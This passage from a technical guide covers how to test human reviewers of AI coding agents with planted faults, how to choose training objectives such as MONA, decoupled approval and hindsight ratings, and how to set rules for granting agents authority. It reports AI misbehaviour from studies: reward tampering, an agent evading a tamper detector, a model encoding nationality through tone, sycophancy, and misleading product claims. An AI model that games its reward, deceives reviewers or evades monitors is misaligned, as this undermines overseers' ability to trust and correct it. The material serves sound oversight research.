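| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 0.43% |
| A reviewer who catches 89% | 97%* | 11% | 0.11% |

\* Taken from real users of Claude Code

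The first row combines a 97 per cent figure from real users, which covers all prompts, with an 86.4 per cent figure from paid testers. If the testers had approved every harmless command, the risk after approval would have been 0.87 per cent. If they had approved harmless commands at the same rate as dangerous ones, the risk would have stayed at 1 per cent and their approvals would have carried no information. The conclusion is about the same across this range.

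The effect on a promotion decision is worse than the small change in risk suggests. If one assistant never proposes a dangerous command and another does so once in every 100 proposals, the reviewer in the first row would be expected to approve 97.0 per cent of the first assistant's proposals and 96.9 per cent of the second's. Both would easily pass a 95 per cent bar. A team would need more than 400,000 prompts from each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 7,000 if the reviewer caught 89 per cent of dangerous commands.

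### Why accepting can be the sensible choice

People can have a low catch rate without being careless or incapable. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a fully rational person may accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

Let G be the gain from a correct decision, B the loss from a wrong one, and L the cost in effort of working out the answer alone. The AI is right with probability p, and the person, after making the effort, with probability q. The expected values are:

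- accept the AI's answer: pG − (1 − p)B
- work it out alone: qG − (1 − q)B − L

Working it out is better than deferring only if (q − p)(G + B) > L, so the person defers unless they are more accurate than the AI by more than L/(G + B).

Suppose that properly checking a command at a permission prompt takes 20 seconds and that 99 per cent of commands are fine. A perfect reviewer is then only one percentage point more accurate than someone who approves everything, so checking is worth the time only if G + B is more than 100 times 20 seconds, or about 33 minutes of work. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, G + B has to be more than five and a half hours. Better assistants therefore make checking less worthwhile, unless the harm from each mistake also grows.

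This calculation counts only the reviewer's own loss. The paid testers lost nothing when they approved the planted command, so clicking through may have been a sensible use of their time. An employee is in a similar position when customers bear the losses from their mistakes. When people accept for this reason, their approvals reflect what they already believed about the assistant, and a team that gives the assistant more authority because of those approvals is mistaking that belief for new evidence.

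Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by paying people for getting the answer right on their own. In the experiment, 180 participants classified distorted images with advice from an AI. A bonus offered only where the AI's confidence was low reduced overreliance and improved results, while a flat bonus for every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. A team that wants better reviews should therefore be wary of rewarding all refusals, and could instead reward people for catching real faults in the actions where their judgement helps most.

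Practitioners describe making similar trade-offs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the requests where, according to the model, closer review is worth the effort.

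These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so they don't measure how many bad requests the same people would catch. Salerno and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, relevant to any promotion rule, that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline and that a tool should not treat them as proof that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

### How to run planted tests

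*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organisations to mix known bad outputs into the ones people are asked to approve, and to measure whether people catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same for banks. A team considering more authority for an assistant could proceed as follows.

1. Choose faults that would matter after the promotion. If the assistant would be allowed to change a customer database, plant a change that touches the wrong customer's records. Include subtle faults as well as glaring ones. Near misses from the team's own history are realistic, but somebody has to establish the right answer first, with enough time to do it properly.
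2. Make the proposal harmless. Either change only the text that the reviewer sees, as in the test with paid testers, or intercept the action after approval. Try the block out before any reviewer sees a planted proposal.
3. Add clean cases, which look unusual but are known to be fine. Without them, a reviewer who refuses anything odd will look perfect.
4. Insert both kinds at random points in ordinary work, early and late in the day, and keep them rare. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not when. Keep the planted proposals out of the acceptance rate and the training data.
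5. Show reviewers the result soon afterwards, with an explanation. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. A reviewer who fears punishment for a miss also has a reason to refuse good work.
6. Repeat the test when the assistant, the prompt or the workload changes, and at regular intervals in any case.

The clean cases let a team separate a reviewer's ability from their willingness to refuse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of faulty cases the reviewer refuses, the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases they refuse, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who can't tell faulty cases from clean ones scores zero.

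In one of Gan and Gan's numerical examples, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent raises the detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. In both cases d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad, is about 0.86, so the reviewer is no more skilled and only refuses more readily. A team that looked only at the detection rate would mistake this for an improvement in skill.

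Ten planted faults are enough for a rough check. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of faults will pass about 99 times in 100, and one who catches half will pass about 5 times in 100. At one planted fault per 100 proposals, the test takes about 1,000 proposals, and the team doesn't have to wait months to see which code needs repair.

A larger test can also correct the approval record. The earlier assistant had 950 approvals and 50 refusals, a log that could reflect either a better assistant or a less careful user. If the user catches 50 of 100 planted faults and refuses none of the clean cases, the 50 real refusals are only about half of the faulty proposals. There were probably about 100, and the user approved the other 50. If the user had caught all 100 planted faults, the same log would imply only about 50 faulty proposals, with few or none approved.

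The estimate is rough. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted faults, the result is compatible with a true catch rate between 40 and 60 per cent, which puts the number of faulty proposals between about 83 and 125. If the reviewer catches 5 of 10, the range is about 62 to 267. One reviewer may take a long time to reach 100 planted faults, and pooling several reviewers' results gives a catch rate for the group but not for each member. The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the assistant makes more faulty proposals than the corrected record suggests.

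Between tests, a team can track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse a proposal. Hsu and colleagues would combine these measurements with planted tests to decide how much autonomy an agent has in practice. If the log shows reviewers approving by reflex, their classification would treat the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain, even if its settings require a person to approve each important step.

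A good test result also goes out of date. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI assistance became routine, although changes in patients or effort could explain some of the drop. In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year. Nobody yet knows how often reviewers of AI agents need testing, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

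## Choosing a training objective that does not reward changing the user

Planted tests can reveal that a reviewer no longer catches faults, but they don't stop training from rewarding an assistant for making reviewers less careful. To stop that, a team has to change the training objective, the quantity that training increases.

A causal diagram of the acceptance loop has four nodes: the output, the user's state, acceptance and reward. The user's state covers what the user believes, wants and bothers to check. Three paths lead from the output to a reward:

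- **Output → acceptance → reward.** The code works, so the user accepts it.
- **Output → user's state → acceptance → reward.** A confident summary makes the user read this change less closely and accept it.
- **Output → user's state → later acceptance → later reward.** After a hundred confident summaries, the user approves the next change without reading it.

A team wants to reward only the first path, but all three end in the same click. Several methods leave one of the other two paths out of the reward calculation. Outputs can still change users, but training no longer favours them for doing so.

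### Rewarding each output only for its own acceptance

The simplest method is to shorten the horizon by rewarding each output only for its own acceptance, not for anything the user accepts later. This removes the third path. In Oberman's model, an assistant that puts no weight on later rounds never sends a cultivating message that would lower its approval in the current round.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how reliable this is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system causes, as when a recommender's users come to like what it recommends. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so it has the same structure as cultivation. A learner with a horizon of one round should always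 defect, and ordinary short-horizon training produced learners that almost always did.

The result changed when the researchers added an outer loop of selection. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and the procedure periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators, although no learner gets a reward for looking ahead. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

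A one-round horizon can fail even without selection. Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because the algorithm usually repeated its previous choice, it mostly cooperated in rounds that already carried the bonus from earlier cooperation. It then credited that bonus to the current choice. An assistant's training data could have the same flaw if a reassuring model mostly serves users it has already reassured.

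Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy moves on before the benefit arrives, and a rival collects it. In the simple tests, this brought cooperation close to its level without selection, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every round. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. In that simulation, selection made recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

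A short horizon also has a drawback. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but lowers trust tomorrow. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. Likewise, a coding assistant that is rewarded at the moment of acceptance has no incentive to avoid a quick fix that the user will regret next week. A short horizon also still rewards flattery that wins immediate approval.

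### Scoring outputs as if the user had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) removes the arrow from the output to the user's state. Before training, designers declare part of the world "delicate", meaning it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

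1. Forecast how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour, such as that of a trusted older model. A cruder option is to assume that it stays as it is.
2. For each candidate output, calculate the reward it would earn if the delicate part followed that forecast, whatever the output really does to it.
3. Train on that reward.

In the paper's toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the calculation assumes the person is still on the path, pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, so it can respond to a change it had no incentive to cause. A penalty on estimated preference shifts,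 by contrast, gives the system a reason to keep people as they are.

In the earlier example of the user who grows careless, ordinary training rewards the assistant for 950 accepted proposals. A path-specific objective that holds the user's attention at its starting level rewards it only for the 900 sound ones, so the assistant gains nothing from the user's carelessness.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the news recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Users' preferences drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. But the drift didn't stop, because even random recommendations changed these users. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that behaviour with no incentive behind it seldom does harm. A reviewer's attention probably isn't stable in this sense. Anyone who sees 500 good changes in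 a row is likely to check the next one less carefully, whatever the training objective, so the team still needs planted tests.

The main practical difficulty is making the forecast. For more than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect the method needs, so the team has to build a simulator or make assumptions about how users respond. A simpler approximation, which the paper treats as a special case, is to learn a model of people's preferences and freeze it. A coding team could use ratings it collected before launch, though these would go out of date as its projects changed.

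The method also can't hold everything about the user fixed, because acceptance has to depend on what the user believes about the proposal. A misleading summary works by changing that belief, and a frozen preference model may still reward the summary because it learned from people whom such summaries persuade.

### Rating one proposal while carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. In the paper's remedy, the model independently generates two proposals for the same situation. One takes effect, the user rates the other, and training uses only that rating. A proposal's influence on the user therefore does not affect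 its own score.

Suppose a plain summary of a code change deserves 75 points and a confident one, which leaves out the doubts, deserves 70. Showing a confident summary also adds 10 points to whatever the user rates next. If the user rates the summary they were shown, the confident one gets 80 and the plain one 75, so training favours the confident one. Now suppose the model shows each kind half the time and the user rates a separately drawn summary. Both kinds then get the bonus half the time, so plain summaries average 80 and confident ones 75. Ratings are still inflated, but by the same amount for both kinds, so training favours the plain one.

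Uesato and colleagues prove that the influence cancels out in this way, on average, if it adds the same amount to every possible rating. The proof does not cover what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular. If a user comes to believe from reading confident summaries that good engineers never hedge, the ratings of later confident summaries will rise more than those of plain ones. Decoupling therefore works better against changes in how generously a user rates everything than against changes in what the user prefers.

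The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can move the blocks to give itself a better score.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action, one-step horizon | 18% | 13.4 |
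| Decoupled approval, one-step horizon | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approving actions one step at a time produced most of the improvement. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Using a detector to penalise tampering did not work, because the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

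In the experiment, a program that already knew the value of every action supplied the approval, so the experiment did not test whether people can supply it. They would have to judge a proposal that nobody had carried out, which is harder than judging a result. Asking for these ratings would also annoy users who came to get work done, so a product could probably ask for only a small sample.

### Approval on reflection

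All of this treats approval as a flawed stand-in for what the user needs. The researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that approval could be the right target if the person giving it had thought carefully. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the target as how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection". Christiano expected this target to be easier to define than a goal for the agent to pursue, and to tolerate mistakes better.

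Pressing Tab half a second after a suggestion appears is a poor estimate of such a judgement. A team could get a better estimate by asking independent reviewers to examine a sample of proposals slowly, using test results and security scans, and training a model to predict their verdicts. The reward would then come from that model instead of from the keypress.

However, an overseer can be influenced too, and much of what the overseer reflects on comes from the assistant. In the study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers had ten minutes per program and still approved more wrong ones after the model was trained. Extra time helps little without evidence from a source other than the assistant, such as tests that somebody else wrote. Over many interactions, an agent might also gain by changing the overseer's standards.

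### Forecasting the value of one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses influence that builds up over several steps. The method, from Google DeepMind, combines an overseer's approval with a one-step horizon. The overseer forecasts how much each step will help with the rest of the task, and the step's reward is that forecast plus any immediate reward. Later events don't affect it. This blocks the third path while avoiding some of the drawbacks of an ordinary short horizon. For example, a clarifying question is rewarded immediately if the overseer can see why it will help.

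In their main coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which earned reward for passing them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected answer. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on hidden tests. MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the program's reward, so easy tests earned nothing extra. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the hidden tests. The researchers had instructed the model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the result demonstrates the mechanism more than it estimates how often it occurs.

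A second experiment shows why the forecast must not come from real results. The model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded their expenses in favourable terms, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little to spare. MONA prevented this when a model judged the rewritten text directly. The coded language came back when the researchers replaced that judgement with the result of a frozen model's loan decision.

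The rewriting step had learned wording that swayed the next decision-maker. In a coding product, the next decision-maker is often the user, so a team that rewards a summary when the user later merges the change creates a similar incentive.

MONA leaves the second path open, because an assistant can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy within a single reply. Writing a program that just stores the expected test answers is another trick that takes only one step. The researchers advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

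MONA also reduces performance, since training will not find good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. In January 2025 the MONA paper advised against using the method on existing systems, on the grounds that they were weak and did low-stakes work. That reason becomes less convincing as a coding assistant gains authority to commit changes on its own. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) provides newer evidence from a small grid world, where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. The paper reproduces the difference between ordinary training and MONA and adds forms of approval that a model learns. Results from a grid world don't show how well this would work with a current language model.

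### Asking again once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a second model simulates the likely outcome, and a rater scores the conversation after seeing that outcome, so the user's expectations don't influence the score. The simulation can contain mistakes as long as the model running it never sees the assistant's words, because the assistant then can't improve the simulated result of a given choice by describing it attractively.

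The researchers used ratings from a language model to train two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings after a simulated outcome. They tested both versions with 200 people. They scored each person's decision −1 if the product lacked a required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
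|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that collected only the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the two. In one example from the paper, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

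This is strong evidence for cases where the outcome is a fact that the user can check, but weaker evidence for flattery. Both kinds of training led to similar scores on a sycophancy benchmark (0.667 with hindsight and 0.700 without, where lower is better), although both models had trained only on shopping. Hindsight also fails when the user's standards have changed. A programmer who no longer minds missing tests will look back on untested code with satisfaction if it hasn't broken yet.

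In the *MONA* paper, Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can reward multi-step strategies, as the loan experiment showed. The disagreement is partly about which failure to prevent, since hindsight discourages single misleading answers, which MONA does not, but may reward the plans that MONA discourages. Hindsight seems better for a shopping assistant that has no further part in the purchase. A coding agent, however, may later write the tests and progress report that people use to judge the outcome, so a team that uses hindsight there needs evidence from something the agent cannot alter.

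### Teaching also changes the user

A team might try to avoid these choices by requiring that the assistant not change its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues show why such a rule is hard to write. In one of their examples, Bob rates a system −100 the first time it exposes him to conspiracy theories. The exposure makes him a believer, so he rates each later exposure +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

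The same numbers could apply to a programmer who hates writing tests. The programmer is furious the first time the assistant insists on them, but the experience changes the programmer's mind, and every later reminder is welcome. Most people would call this teaching, yet it is mathematically identical to Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone.

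They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Four of them correspond closely to choices that a product team might make.

| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system can gain by making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing once the user has changed |
| The user's at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
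| Those the user would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping someone improve on them |

Even the third option can reward changing the user. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him, and it keeps encouraging him after he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it.

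Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. The rule protects Bob, but with the same numbers it also rules out the lessons about testing, because the programmer at the start would have refused them. In many settings, a system can satisfy the rule only by doing nothing. The rule also requires an estimate of what would happen without the system, which a team might get from a group of people who don't have the assistant.

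Developers can ask people in advance how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't explicitly include such wishes and suggest adding them. A programmer who asks to get better at testing has agreed to that particular influence, and the team can measure it with exercises the programmer does alone. Without such a request, it is safer not to reward changing the user in either direction. The assistant can still explain why tests matter, but training won't reward the explanation for making the programmer easier to please.

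### Objectives for one coding assistant

A single coding assistant may complete lines, write whole features and remember a user's habits for months. These functions expose the user to different risks, so they don't need the same training objective.

| Use of the assistant | Suitable objective | What the team still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a line or two | Acceptance of that suggestion alone | Whether hard but useful suggestions disappear |
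| Adjusting style that only the user can judge | Decoupled ratings from a small sample | Whether the user's taste moves towards the assistant's habits |
| Fixing bugs, with results known in days | Ratings in hindsight, using tests the assistant cannot edit | Faults that appear months later |
| Writing tests and then code | MONA, with separate approval for each step | Work that misleads the reviewer within one step |
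| Working with one user for months | A path-specific objective, or ratings by outsiders | Whether the user's attention falls anyway |
| Teaching a skill the user has asked to learn | Performance without the assistant | Skills that the exercises leave out |

For line completion, the method that takes the least effort is probably good enough, because a short suggestion has little room for persuasion and the programmer sees the code immediately. Reviewers who spent their time on decoupled ratings for single lines would have less time for the changes that can do damage.

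The expensive methods are most justified for an agent that works with one person for months and may earn the right to act alone. If other reviewers can judge the work, the agent's training should not use that person's raw approvals. Those reviewers should not be regular users of the assistant, or their standards may drift in the same way. They can judge the plan, the tests and the code separately, which combines outside ratings with the step-by-step approval in MONA. Caps and resets on reliance would still be useful, since none of these objectives limits how much a user comes to depend on an assistant that works well.

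No experiment has compared all these methods on the same product. The recommendations are based on which causal link each method removes, and the evidence for them comes mostly from small models and simulations. A team should therefore try an objective on a few users first and plant errors to test whether those users keep catching them at the same rate.

### Choosing between versions can bring the incentive back

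A team can remove the user's state from the training reward but restore its influence when deciding which version to ship. A company that runs several versions for three months and keeps the one with the highest acceptance is doing a slower form of the selection that Krueger and colleagues tested.

If a team trains 20 versions with an objective that ignores changes in the user, the versions will still differ by chance in quality and in how much they lead users to check less. Suppose these two differences are independent, and each shifts acceptance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The version with the highest acceptance will then be about 2.6 points above the average, with half of that advantage coming from better work and half from less careful users.

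Rotating users between versions, as in context swapping, would give each version users with some habits formed by the others. The failure in the recommender simulation is a reason not to depend on this. A more direct method is to have people who have used none of the versions judge all of them on the same tasks, with evidence from hidden tests. If these judges measured quality perfectly, the version they picked from the 20 would be about 1.9 points above average in quality instead of 1.3. The team can still use acceptance and usage to check whether a release has broken something, provided it doesn't use them to pick the winner.

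## Setting the rule that grants and withdraws authority

A training objective shapes what an assistant proposes. The team still has to decide which proposals the assistant may carry out without asking, and when to withdraw that permission. Product teams and researchers have put forward four main kinds of rule: a threshold on approvals, a trust score, a prediction of what the user would permit, and an automated check of each action. The rules differ mainly in the evidence they use. Economists have studied the same problem in firms, and two of their results help explain why past approvals are weaker evidence than they seem.

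### Formal authority and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with the right to choose a project may know so little about the options that they approve whatever a subordinate recommends. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice.

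In the model, the manager gains B from the best project. A manager who doesn't investigate still gets B if the subordinate has found a good project (probability e) and the subordinate's favourite is also the best one for the manager (probability α). Investigating is therefore worth (1 − αe)B, before subtracting the effort it takes. This is 0.19B if both probabilities are 0.9, and about 0.10B if both are 0.95. As the subordinate improves, the manager has less reason to investigate, and real authority shifts to the subordinate without anyone deciding to delegate it.

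When a user approves an assistant's proposals without reading them, removing the approval prompt changes little, because the proposals already determine what happens. But those approvals are not evidence that removing the prompt is safe.

In the theory, delegation also motivates subordinates, who put more effort into finding good projects when they expect the manager not to overrule them. This reason to delegate applies poorly to software, because an assistant with fixed weights does not lose motivation when a user rejects its work. The main gain from giving it more authority is therefore saving the reviewer time.

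Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an adviser who may share the listener's interests or have opposite ones. The listener learns after each round whether the advice was true. An adviser with opposite interests has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, because a lie would end their influence, but has reason to lie once the stakes are high enough. Suppose such an adviser gains 1 per round by staying trusted, and each round counts for 95 per cent of the one before. Honesty is then worth 20 in total, so the adviser gains by lying only if the lie brings in more than 20. This adviser is reliable when a lie would gain 5 but not when it would gain 50, and their record from the low-stakes rounds is identical to an honest adviser's.

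An assistant can perform well on small actions and badly on large ones without scheming. Its training may have included thousands of small edits and very few database migrations, so it may be worse at migrations. Whether or not the assistant is scheming, a team can infer little about how it will handle large actions from a good record on small ones.

### A threshold on approvals

The simplest rule promotes the assistant when reviewers approve more than a set share of its work, such as 95 per cent, without changes. This rule is appealing because reviewers already produce the record and anyone can check the arithmetic.

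A percentage doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, nine approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both give 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56 to almost 100 per cent with ten decisions, and from 82 to 95 per cent with a hundred. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 95 per cent, a team would need 59 unmodified approvals in a row.

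The handbook also warns against leaving out proposals that users rejected or ignored until they timed out. Suppose a user approves 900 of 1,000 proposals, rejects 40 and lets 60 time out. Leaving the 60 out of the log raises the approval rate from 90 per cent to 95.7, and the assistant meets the threshold.

Better counting does not solve the main problem, which is that a better assistant and a less careful user can produce the same log.

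### Trust scores

A trust score changes after every action and can give serious actions more weight. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, describe a system in which each agent has a level that determines what information it may see and act on. Success means completing an operation without a violation, such as harmful output or an action unrelated to the task. A separate reasoning model, the verifier, approves changes of level. If S is the total weight of the clean operations among the last 100, and F the total weight of the violations, the score is

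(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

The constants come from a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely before any evidence. If the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98, the verifier can promote the agent by one level. A larger promotion requires a longer history, of 150 or 200 operations. An agent that commits a violation immediately loses access to the kind of information it mishandled.

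If every operation has a weight of 1, the score passes 0.98 after 49 clean operations (50/51). An agent with 99 clean operations and one violation has the same score (100/102).

SAFEFLOW's weights offer some protection against the problem Sobel describes, because operations on sensitive information count for more. If routine operations have a weight of 0.1, 100 clean ones give a score of only 11/12, or 0.917, which is below the 0.98 needed for promotion. With a weight of 2, an agent would need only 25 clean operations. The designer sets these weights and can therefore make promotion easy or impossible without changing the threshold.

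*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a score that starts at 0.8, falls quickly and recovers slowly. A normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly, such as a denied request, cuts the score by 30 per cent. One anomaly lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. After two anomalies it loses permission to make changes, and after three it loses all its permissions.

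This asymmetry makes sense when a bad action does far more harm than a good action does good, but it also means that false alarms can sharply lower an agent's score. If 1 per cent of outcomes count as anomalies, the score averages about 0.77 in the long run, whether the agent caused them or the detector was wrong. In the paper's banking example, sending money requires a score of 0.8, so a well-behaved agent monitored by a slightly faulty detector would often lack that permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, under which an agent lost all authority after anywhere from 1 to 10 anomalies, so a team has to choose how many to tolerate.

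The same trust score also should not be enough to unlock every action. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes dividing trust by the risk of the particular action. The agent proceeds if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is middling, and stops if it is low. For example, if trust is 0.9, the ratio is 3 for an action with a risk of 0.3 and about 1.1 for one with a risk of 0.8, so a team could let the first run and require approval for the second. The hard part is measuring trust and risk on a common scale.

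Both scores depend on how outcomes are labeled. SAFEFLOW and AgentCap label violations and anomalies without using the user's approval. If a team counted approvals as successes instead, the formula would give a precise-looking number with the same weakness as the approval threshold.

### Predicting what the user would permit

A third approach uses a person's past decisions to predict whether they would allow the next request. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share with tools such as a travel booking service. To predict each person's choices, they combined a language model, which received that person's earlier decisions, with a method that learns from people who made similar choices.

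The argument for predicting users' choices is that people differ from one another, but each person is fairly consistent. Participants let the assistant always share data in 56 per cent of entertainment requests and 22 per cent of financial ones, and many made the same choice throughout a domain. A single policy would annoy some users and expose data that others want kept private, while asking every time would tire everyone.

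The combined model matched 85.1 per cent of people's decisions, but a program that granted every request would have matched 69 per cent. More importantly, the model granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people wanted refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate but covered only 25.9 per cent of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest.

A perfect prediction of the user's decisions would also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected 14,682 decisions about phone permissions from 307 people for *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). People denied only 55 per cent of the requests that had no apparent benefit or were unrelated to what the app was doing.

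Groschupp and colleagues also asked each participant to describe their privacy preferences and gave the description to a language model. This brought the model's decisions closer to the participant's own, but did not always make them safer. For a Mistral model, the share of those unjustified requests that the user had denied but the model allowed doubled from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent. Adding the descriptions made GPT-4o more cautious.

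When people and the personalised model disagreed, people sided with the model 49 per cent of the time after reading its reasons. They did so more often when it had refused something they had allowed. Some had probably overlooked a detail, but a persuasive explanation could also have changed their minds, so their later agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

Promoting an assistant for accurately predicting the user's decisions therefore has the same weakness as promoting it for passing an approval threshold. If a user has begun to approve half of all faulty changes, an accurate model of that user will also approve half of them, with no human review.

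### Checking each action

Claude Code's auto mode checks each risky action when it comes up, regardless of the assistant's approval rate. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides which actions to allow. Actions that only read files run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which users can undo through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the action again and reasons in writing before deciding. Auto mode also suspends saved permissions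 broad enough to allow almost any command, so a user who clicked "always allow" in the past does not bypass the check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's commands, but not the assistant's explanations or the results its tools return. An assistant might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was certainly its own, and a classifier that read this could accept it as evidence. Withholding the explanations prevents them from influencing the classifier's decision, as a confident summary can influence a human reviewer's.

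In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the assistant's messages and tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. One that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, however, if the assistant cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the assistant found the number in a real search or made it up.

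| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

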